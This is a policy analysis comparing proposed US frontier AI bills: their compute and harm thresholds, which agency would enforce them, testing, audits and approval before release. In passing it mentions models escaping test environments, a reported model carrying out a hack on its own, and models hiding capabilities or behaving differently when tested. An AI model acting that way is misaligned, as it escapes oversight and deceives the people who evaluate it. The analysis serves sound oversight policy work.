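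Each has to carry a foreseeable risk of harm on the scale in the table, from a single incident. The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is also a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity. Property damage doesn't include a fall in the value of shares, so a stock market crash might not qualify even if investors lost trillions. (The sponsors' summary gives the human threshold as "50+", but the bill requires more than 50.)

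FRONTIER also has an unusual standard for acceptable risk, under which a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. A model expected to bring great medical advances could therefore be allowed more risk than one that writes advertising copy. Assessors would have to compare quantities that nobody can measure well, and after a disaster the company and the government would probably disagree about whether the benefits had outweighed the risk.

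Most of the events that FRONTIER calls critical safety incidents do not have to involve injury or damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes this and suggests that any model that breaks out of its testing environment has evaded its developer's control and so meets the definition. That is a natural reading, but the July bill never defines loss of control, so a company could argue that it had not lost control of a model that engineers stopped ten minutes after it left its test environment. The deception clause is narrower because it applies only outside tests designed to provoke deception, and only if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

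The June draft did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, and its list of critical safety incidents left out deception by the model, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill added both, which brought it closer to the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that core elements of such laws were inspiring a possible federal bill. Because the July bill's threshold applies to each incident separately, a model could help with 30 attacks that each killed five people, 150 in total, without any of the attacks reaching it.

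Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking to add wording on model containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A containment clause could settle the argument over the ten-minute escape if it specified which boundaries a developer must maintain and what counts as a breach.

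The SAFE AI Act would address harm partly by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the trigger for the bill's emergency power as "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase is easier to apply in a crisis than a count of likely deaths, but it leaves more to the official's judgment. FRONTIER's nearest equivalent is "imminent catastrophic risk", which requires a present or impending risk and keeps the same threshold of harm.

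### Who can change the thresholds

The Romney bill would leave Congress the most control over which models are covered. The Commerce Secretary would recommend any needed changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years. The Secretary would have to base these recommendations on what models can do in the five risk areas, and only a new law could put them into effect.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could write a new definition as a rule, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Because the bill provides no faster procedure, the resolution would go through the same steps as an ordinary bill and would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. The practical advantage over the Romney bill is that the department would already have written the new text.

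The July FRONTIER Act would let an agency official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Any increase would apply no sooner than 180 days after publication, and the official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years.

The limit on lowering the compute threshold appears to conflict with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if officials found a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, they would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

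### Does training compute still track danger?

The best-known evidence against compute thresholds is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning added to R1's total, but far too little to reach the threshold. All three bills would have excluded R1 while covering a less capable model trained with 30 times the compute.

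DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train much smaller models, a method called distillation. These models gained some of R1's skill at a fraction of the cost. None of the three bills clearly counts the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total.

The bills' thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses after training. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models run longer on each problem, so the same model can be much more capable for a user who pays for more computing time. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of computing power mentions the resources used to run models, but its threshold counts only training compute.

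A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to train models that exceed 10^26 operations but are well behind the leading ones. That is a good reason to let an agency raise the threshold, but raising it would exclude still more of the efficient models.

Compute may still be useful despite these examples. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, four months before R1 appeared. If dangerous abilities also appear first in the biggest developers' models, a law that covers those developers could reveal the danger while there is still time to prepare. It couldn't contain the danger once smaller models catch up. None of the 2025 models discussed here caused harm on the scale of FRONTIER's definition, so they are better evidence about capability than about danger.

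Compute also helps with enforcement because it leaves physical traces. The Romney bill would require data centers to report to the government if they could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a center would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Officials could compare its report with a developer's own count. This would help because outside estimates are rough, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not published the parameter and token counts of their best models.

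A threshold based on capability would match lawmakers' concerns more closely, but a law that requires evaluations needs another way to decide which models to evaluate. Test results can also mislead if a model hides its capabilities, behavior that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats as scheming.

In 2026, sponsors began to rely on more than compute. The July FRONTIER Act directed officials to consider efficiency but gave them no way to lower the threshold. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Such limits would address capability growth directly, but CAISI would need a reliable way to measure it.

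The European Union's AI Act already combines a compute threshold with the power to designate individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold if they have equivalent capabilities or impact. Congress could also combine the two and keep the 10^26 threshold. It would have to change the July FRONTIER Act to let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them, and to designate individual models. It would also have to exempt designated models from the 180-day delay, because otherwise a model designated after an incident would stay outside the law for another six months.

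## Which agency would carry out each bill

A government agency would have to test the models a bill covers, read their developers' reports or order a company to shut a model down. The Romney bill, both versions of the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would give that work to the Commerce Department. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give it to the Energy Department, and the bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give it to Homeland Security. The size of the office each bill would create also matters, because an agency that lacks the staff to use its new powers won't be much help in an emergency.

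### The center that already tests models

Commerce already has a small team for this work. The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so a future Secretary could reshape it without new legislation.

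Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, that would pay for about 33 people and no computing. Britain gave its equivalent body an initial £100 million in 2023. CAISI has also lost expertise. Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had left by late summer 2026.

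A bill by Obernolte that cleared the House Science Committee in the summer would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Roll Call reports that he also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin of Texas, supported a higher budget but wanted to settle the amount later.

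The House Science Committee text (2026) gives Commerce 60 days to establish the center, which is feasible because most of it already exists. For most of the frontier bills, the agencies responsible would have less in place to build on.

### What each bill provides

The table compares the two Senate bills with the June and July versions of the Obernolte-Trahan text.

| Text | Who would run it | Staff and hiring | Money | Classified expertise |
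|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | A new Commerce under secretary, chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate | At least eight people on loan from other agencies, and up to 50 hires outside civil-service rules | $50 million | Loaned staff from the National Security Agency (NSA), the nuclear weapons agency and others |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Secretary, with no separate program head | No provisions | No authorization | Classified testing within the Energy Department |
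| Great American AI Act (June draft) | A CAISI director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Pay above the normal federal scale for technical experts | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 | A testbed run partly by the Energy Department |
| July FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce under secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary | No provisions | Fees that cover only the cost of registering developers | No provisions in the sponsors' summary |

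Romney's Senate bill has the most complete design. It requires the head of its AI Safety Review Office to have national security experience. Eight agencies would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. They include the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Many of these employees would already have security clearances, while a new recruit from an AI company might wait months for one.

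The under secretary could also hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people without following the usual civil-service law. That would help recruitment because the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers.

The Romney bill's $50 million is five times the most that CAISI could receive for fiscal 2026, but the figures aren't quite comparable because CAISI's money is for one year, while the bill authorizes a single sum without specifying a year. If the office filled all 50 special positions at $400,000 a year each, they would cost $20 million a year and use up the sum in two and a half years. The office would also have duties well beyond testing models, such as collecting reports from large data centers and writing rules on how chip sellers and cloud companies must check their foreign customers.

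Its main weakness in an emergency is the confirmation process. Commerce would have 180 days to establish the office, but the under secretary would have to design the tests, issue the standards and decide whether to block a model. The bill doesn't designate anyone to do this before the Senate confirms a nominee. After a disaster, senators might act within days, or they might spend months arguing over the person who would control the release of every frontier model.

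The program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would start sooner and with far fewer resources. The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set it up. It would offer "standardized and classified testing" and, where feasible, bring in independent assessors. The bill leaves the program's leadership, staffing and budget to the department. Congress would probably have to fund the program in a separate bill, or the Secretary would have to reassign staff from other work.

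### The office in the July FRONTIER Act

The objection that the July FRONTIER Act barely creates its own regulator is fair. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of the definitions section, which adds only that the Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections of the bill and mentions no staff, hiring authority or budget for the office. The under secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only enough to pay for running the register they must appear on.

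The office would have a heavy workload from the start. It would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days and take public comment on each. Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days, which leaves four or five months to appoint the under secretary, recruit staff, draft the rules and respond to comments. By the same deadline, the office would have to set up confidential channels for reporting safety incidents and catastrophic risks, and it would then have to review every report developers submit.

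It would also license the IVOs. Before licensing one, the under secretary must find that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. Relying on private assessors would reduce the number of government experts required, but even if a panel of outside experts advised on the plans, the office would still need people who know enough about testing frontier models to spot a bad one.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft put CAISI's director in charge of most of this work, with $100 million a year, higher pay for experts and broader power to charge fees. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. The sponsors may have meant to address CAISI in Obernolte's separate bill, but if Congress passed both bills, Commerce would have two AI offices with no clear division of work.

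The July design has one advantage over the Romney bill, because the Commerce Secretary could name the under secretary on the day the President signs the law. The department's other under secretaries all need Senate confirmation. But a Secretary who can appoint this official alone can probably also dismiss them, so the under secretary would have little protection if they reached a conclusion the administration disliked.

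Congress could also fund the new office without an authorization. CAISI has operated without one, and after an incident Congress could put the money in an emergency spending bill. Finding experienced people would be harder, and building a working team would take more than a month after the money was approved.

The revised FRONTIER Act may address some of this. Hashim and colleagues describe a new regulator in Commerce that would set up an evaluation system, which sounds more substantial than a line in the definitions. However, their comparison doesn't cover how the regulator's head would be appointed, its hiring rules or its budget. It omits the same details for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, so none of the three clearly solves the July bill's staffing problem.

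The bills differ in how many government testers they would need. Under the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, IVOs would carry out assessments. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and give CAISI some of the regulator's powers. When the sponsors released their outline in November, Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Under the December draft, government evaluators would do that checking.

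That would take more public money, though perhaps not an impossible amount. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on another proposed framework, counts roughly five frontier labs. Ten evaluators at each lab would make 50 people, who would cost $15 million a year at $300,000 each. That is more than CAISI's 2026 appropriation but less than the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill.

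The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are so few companies to cover. It also warns that a testing requirement will constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. That warning applies to every bill here that the Commerce Department would carry out. An understaffed regulator that must approve each model can delay safe releases or approve models without examining them closely, and companies will press hard for the latter.

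### Commerce, Energy or a security agency?

The best argument for Commerce is that it already does related work. Its CAISI has tested frontier models and has working relationships with the companies that make them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also controls exports of advanced chips, so it knows something about where the computing power is.

The department also has weaknesses as a regulator. Part of its mission is to promote American business, and its officials could come under pressure to approve a product that brings in billions of dollars. NIST mostly writes voluntary standards and has little experience barring companies from selling products. Commerce also lacks its own experts on nuclear weapons and foreign hackers. The AI Safety Institute tried to fill that gap in November 2024 with a task force on national security testing that included the Defense, Energy and Homeland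 Security departments and the NSA. But a task force depends on its members' willingness to help, while the Romney bill would require agencies to lend staff.

The Department of Energy's advantage is its national laboratories. Much information about nuclear weapon design is secret by law, and an evaluator without clearance to see it can't tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have staff who can, as well as secure buildings and some of the world's largest supercomputers. Anthropic began working with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration in 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks, so this arrangement has already worked on a small scale.

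The Hawley-Blumenthal program would have to cover models that deceive their developers or escape from test environments, and it's less clear that weapons laboratories are the right place to study them. The Department of Energy would also be testing its own partners, because its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, enlists leading AI companies to speed up scientific research.

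In their statements in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley and Blumenthal argued for mandatory testing in general but didn't explain why they chose the Energy Department. Blumenthal said the bill would ensure that "a federal entity is on the lookout". The U.S. Senate text suggests they weren't committed to keeping the program at Energy permanently. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days of enactment the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight and say whether it needs a new office or agency.

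The case for a security agency is strongest once something has gone wrong. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the Lieu-Moran bill came out after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. If a model were moving through other companies' networks, Homeland Security would have a head start over Commerce, which would have to find out whom to call. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, helps businesses and public utilities respond to cyberattacks and already has contacts at many of the organizations that a rogue model might attack.

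CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first half of 2025. It responds to attacks on computer systems and has no large team for testing AI models. The Secretary of Homeland Security would therefore depend on others to judge whether a model is dangerous, which is presumably why the bill requires consultation with other officials before a shutdown.

Intelligence agencies also have knowledge that a civilian regulator can't easily get. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the NSA breaks codes itself, it is well placed to judge how serious such a discovery is. But it works in secret, and a developer challenging its decision might not be allowed to see the evidence.

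Commerce looks like the most practical choice for a law passed in a hurry, provided that other agencies have to help. Congress could copy the Romney bill's staff loans and hiring rules into the July FRONTIER Act in about a page, and take the budget from the June draft. Starting with Energy would make more sense if the incident involved nuclear or other weapons, because its laboratories would then do the hardest part of the work.

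### What the White House already does

The executive branch has acted before Congress has chosen an agency. On 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the White House issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models for government review, according to FedScoop. The reviews are voluntary, like the agreements the AI Safety Institute reached with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

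A White House body called the SI Force has since gone further and given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. No frontier AI statute supports that deadline, so the administration would have to enforce it through other powers, such as its control over federal contracts, or rely on companies to cooperate. Companies have good reasons to cooperate, since they want government business and few would choose a public fight with the White House over safety.

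The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting this practice into law. Hashim and colleagues say its approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which implies that the voluntary reviews already work somewhat like a license. A company can still legally refuse a review today, but the act would require it to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Both versions of the FRONTIER Act would write outside assessment into law, but the July bill would give large developers a year from enactment to hire an auditor. If the President signed it at the end of January 2027, the duty would begin at the end of January 2028, 13 months after the SI Force's deadline. The largest companies would also need an IVO, and an auditor they had hired for the White House might not qualify for a license. Congress could keep companies from paying twice for the same work by letting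 existing auditors continue under a temporary license while the under secretary writes the rules.

Other bills would replace more of the current system. The SAFE AI Act would have government employees do the testing that the SI Force expects companies to buy from outsiders. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory and assign it to the Department of Energy, which would leave CAISI's role uncertain. The Romney bill would move decisions to a new office but keep the AI Safety Institute for technical advice. Lieu and Moran would add a power to shut down models, and the voluntary reviews could continue.

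The July FRONTIER Act would also limit what the White House could do by itself. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. If the SI Force learned of such a risk, it would have to persuade the Secretary to act.

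## Testing, audits and approval before release

The bills differ most in what they would require of a company before it releases a frontier model. The requirements range from publishing a safety plan and hiring auditors to waiting for government approval.

### Publication and audit: the July FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, starts by requiring each large developer to write a safety framework. The framework must name the developer's risk thresholds, explain how the developer checks each model against them and describe how it protects its model weights from theft. The under secretary's rules would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and each developer would choose its own thresholds within those requirements.

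The company must then comply with its framework, which makes the bill stronger than it first appears. If the framework rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the release, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. But the company could change the framework first. It would have 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification, so it could release the model four weeks before explaining the change.

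Every frontier developer, even in the lowest tier, must also publish a report on each new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses, the results of any risk assessments and how outsiders were involved in them. Developers can publish it at the same time as they release the model, so nobody outside the company has to read it beforehand. Smaller developers may have little to put in it, because the bill requires the results of assessments made under a framework, and only large developers must have a framework.

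Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. For very large developers, that job goes to an IVO, which assesses whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessments run in a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends the under secretary and the company a report that lists weaknesses and recommends fixes.
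2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the under secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report again within seven days. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a company substantially changes a model.

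A company can release a model at any point in this cycle. It must describe its response to each recommended fix, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to make the fix. The under secretary's rules could. The government itself can intervene only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds one must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release by emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* fairly describes the bill as one that would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

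The bill also forbids large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they are on a federal register. A company registers by paying a fee and filing a form about its owners, offices and contacts. Registration is weaker than a safety license because the bill gives the under secretary no safety grounds for turning a company away.

### Compulsory participation: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

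The U.S. Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the Energy Department's testing program and handing over the materials it requests, but the ban doesn't mention test results.

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that it would keep a model off the market until it met them. After testing, the department would give the company a formal report on the risks it had found. The company could then release the model immediately, even if the model had helped testers design a nerve agent.

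Biometric Update came closer when it wrote that developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. That still goes slightly beyond the bill's text, which doesn't define participation or require the department to finish testing before a release. An Energy Secretary could insist on finishing the tests first, and a company facing daily fines might choose to wait, but a company that refused would have a reasonable case in court.

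The bill is mainly meant to collect evidence, with the stated purpose of giving Congress data for later decisions. The Energy Secretary must also recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. The department would have to use testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, arrange blind evaluations by outsiders. This is a sensible way to find out which tests the law should require. The problem with using the bill as an emergency measure is that officials could discover that a model was dangerous and then have to ask Congress for the power to stop it.

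### Review with a veto: the Romney bill

The Romney bill does include a veto, but leaves the testing to the developer. The U.S. Senate text tells the under secretary to design an evaluation for the five listed threats, along with standard rubrics for judging the results. A release would then go through these steps:

1. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model, then sends the under secretary the results and written notice that it wants to deploy.
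2. The under secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice. During the review the office can demand more material from the company and get help from other agencies.
3. The under secretary tells the company the outcome within five days, and may prohibit deployment if the model still poses too great a risk to national security.
4. A blocked company receives an explanation and can request a second review, which the office must finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to decide.

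A company that went through every stage could wait 95 days for the first decision, 95 for the second and 90 for the appeal. The total is 280 days, or just over nine months, plus the time the company took to prepare its requests.

The review is optional, so a model can be released because an overworked office didn't look at it. A more serious gap is that the bill bans the release of a model the under secretary has prohibited, but never expressly tells a company to wait for the decision. Read literally, it would let a company send its notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The drafters surely expected a waiting period, and the office could probably create one by regulation, but if Congress took up the bill in a hurry, it would be safer to add a sentence to the statute requiring one.

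The gap matters most when a company publishes a model's weights. The office could order a company to close an online service three months after launch, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

### Prior approval: the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, whereas the Romney bill allows the release unless an official objects. If understaffed, the MONITOR regulator would therefore build up a backlog, while the Romney office would let models through unexamined.

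Schiff's release of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Schiff (2026) had given his reasons in more detail three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He favored placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. The MONITOR Act would rely on IVOs for its assessments.

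An approval law's strictness depends on what happens when the regulator runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a different proposal on this point. That proposal would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. An approval law would have much the same weakness if it treated a missed deadline as approval. If the law set no deadline, officials could stop a model by ignoring the application.

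According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Officials could then block a model without having said in advance how safe it had to be, which would make their decisions harder for companies to predict and probably harder to defend in court.

### Government evaluators and limits on capability: the SAFE AI Act

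Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside each company would test a model before internal use and again before release. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet standards written by the government, and that the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Rep. Sara Jacobs said when her office released the bill's outline.

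In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made a similar request. They called for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, and for mandatory, independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. The July FRONTIER Act meets only part of this minimum, since companies would still choose many of their own thresholds. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the bill a step in the right direction but said important issues remained. Encode AI later signed the letter, so even groups that welcomed the bill may insist on stronger requirements.

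The most novel part of the SAFE AI Act is CAISI's power to limit the growth of models' capabilities or the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people directing the work.

A power to limit the pace of development would keep test results relevant. Suppose evaluators need six weeks to test a model properly, and a company's AI systems produce a better one every two weeks. By the time the evaluators finish, the company has three newer models. More staff would help up to a point, but some tests take time however many people run them.

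Other members of Congress have proposed weaker and stronger measures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop new models, without giving it power to slow that development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents that bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban needs a workable definition of superintelligence. CAISI could instead set its limits and revise them as it learned more, though companies would press it to loosen them.

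### One model under five bills

In a hypothetical case, one of the largest developers has trained a model well above the compute threshold. The model can guide a person with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus when its safeguards are off, and it refuses 98 of 100 attempts to get that help when they are on. The company considers this good enough and plans to release the model to paying customers on 1 June. In this scenario, each bill has been law for several years and its regulator has written all the rules.

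| Bill | Who could stop the release | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act | A court, if an attorney general sues | Once it's clear that the release would break the company's framework | The framework and the company's test results |
| July FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | At any time, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | An IVO's referral or other information |
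| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody, if the company cooperates | Only while the company refuses to take part or withholds materials | The refusal; bad test results don't count |
| Romney bill | The under secretary | Within 95 days of accepting the company's notice | The company's results on the government's test, plus any material the office requests |
| MONITOR Act | The new Commerce regulator | Until it approves the release | An IVO's assessment |
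| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | Before release, after testing that begins before internal use | The evaluators' own tests, judged against binding standards |

Even with the 98% refusal rate, a person who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once, if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. Whether the model is released therefore depends a lot on who decides what counts as safe enough.

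Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company makes the first decision about release. If its framework requires a 95% refusal rate and the model meets it, the release complies. The IVO could call that threshold inadequate, but the company could still release the model while the two exchanged letters. The Commerce Secretary could step in only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would object that nobody was trying to make the virus. The government could answer that the bill requires only a present risk of mass casualties, not an attack already under way.

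Under the Romney bill, the under secretary would decide. If the office accepted the company's notice on 1 February and opened a review, it would give the company an answer by about 7 May, in time for the launch. The veto would probably apply, since the model gives help with a biological weapon that a person couldn't get without it. But the office would rely on tests the company ran on its own product. It could ask for more material if the results looked suspicious, but they would be less likely to look suspicious if the company hadn't tried very hard to break its safeguards.

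The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem most directly because government employees would run the tests, and they would also see the model earlier. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could hold the model back without proving it was dangerous, so a doubtful result would probably be enough to delay the launch. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the model would still go on sale on 1 June even if the Energy Department understood the danger better than anyone.

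### How much delay?

Companies object that this would slow them down. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Supporters of the July bill answer that its duties fall on very few companies. In statements collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for focusing on the few frontier developers and leaving everyone else alone. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, also called it a targeted bill in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

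That is a good answer for the July bill, whose audits can continue while a company releases models. It doesn't help much with a veto or an approval law, because the few companies covered would still have to wait to release their models. Maloy replies that these companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. A company could also avoid some of the delay by filing early and finishing other work during the review.

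Requiring approval before release could also delay safety improvements. If a company found a way to raise its model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 99.9%, it might need permission to release the safer version. An approval law should let companies release such fixes immediately and submit the evidence afterwards.

### Are the tests good enough?

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one, because testers may miss the right prompt or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Mistakes do more harm under an approval law, where a wrong result either keeps a safe model from the public or gives an unsafe one the government's endorsement.

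Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, accepts that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, and concludes that Congress should rely on competing verifiers instead of fixed rules. The July bill gives verifiers a reason to keep up, because an IVO would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

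This rewards an IVO for reporting every weakness it finds. It will do less to expose bad testing, because catastrophes are rare and a careless IVO could go years without a visible failure. The bill allows the under secretary to order a second IVO to repeat some assessments, which could help expose bad testing. Competition might also push standards down if companies look for the most lenient IVO.

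### Auditors who depend on the companies

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies would still select and pay their auditors and IVOs.

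The audits of the energy company Enron are a well-known example of what can go wrong. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so it had good reason not to upset its client. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

The July bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. IVOs must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether they remain independent. But the bill doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest for the yearly auditor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, also wants Congress to clarify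 some of the auditing provisions. The simplest improvement would be for the under secretary to assign the IVO and collect its fee from the company.

Government evaluators would avoid the payment problem, though they might hope for a better-paid job at the company they inspect. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees outside evaluation as a fast way to build capacity beyond the executive branch. Speed would matter after an incident, and experienced people at private organizations could start work sooner than new federal employees.

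### Keeping model weights secret

Evaluators often need access to a model's internals to test it well, but anyone who steals its weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Each additional copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill creates the greatest risk of theft because the Energy Department could request the weights. The department has experience guarding nuclear secrets, but the bill sets no rules for storing or destroying what companies hand over.

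The July FRONTIER Act would let a company make its yearly auditors work on its premises and restrict the notes and copies they take. IVOs have stronger rights. A company can impose only narrowly tailored security rules on them, and the IVO must disclose any serious limit on its access in its report. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also work inside the companies, so the weights might never have to leave. But the evaluators would probably depend on the company's computers and staff to run their tests, so the law would need to guarantee them enough of both.

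## Emergency orders, penalties and liability

A model can pass every check before release and still turn out to be dangerous. The government would then have to learn of the danger, stop the model and make the company obey. Most of the bills cover only some of these steps.

### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

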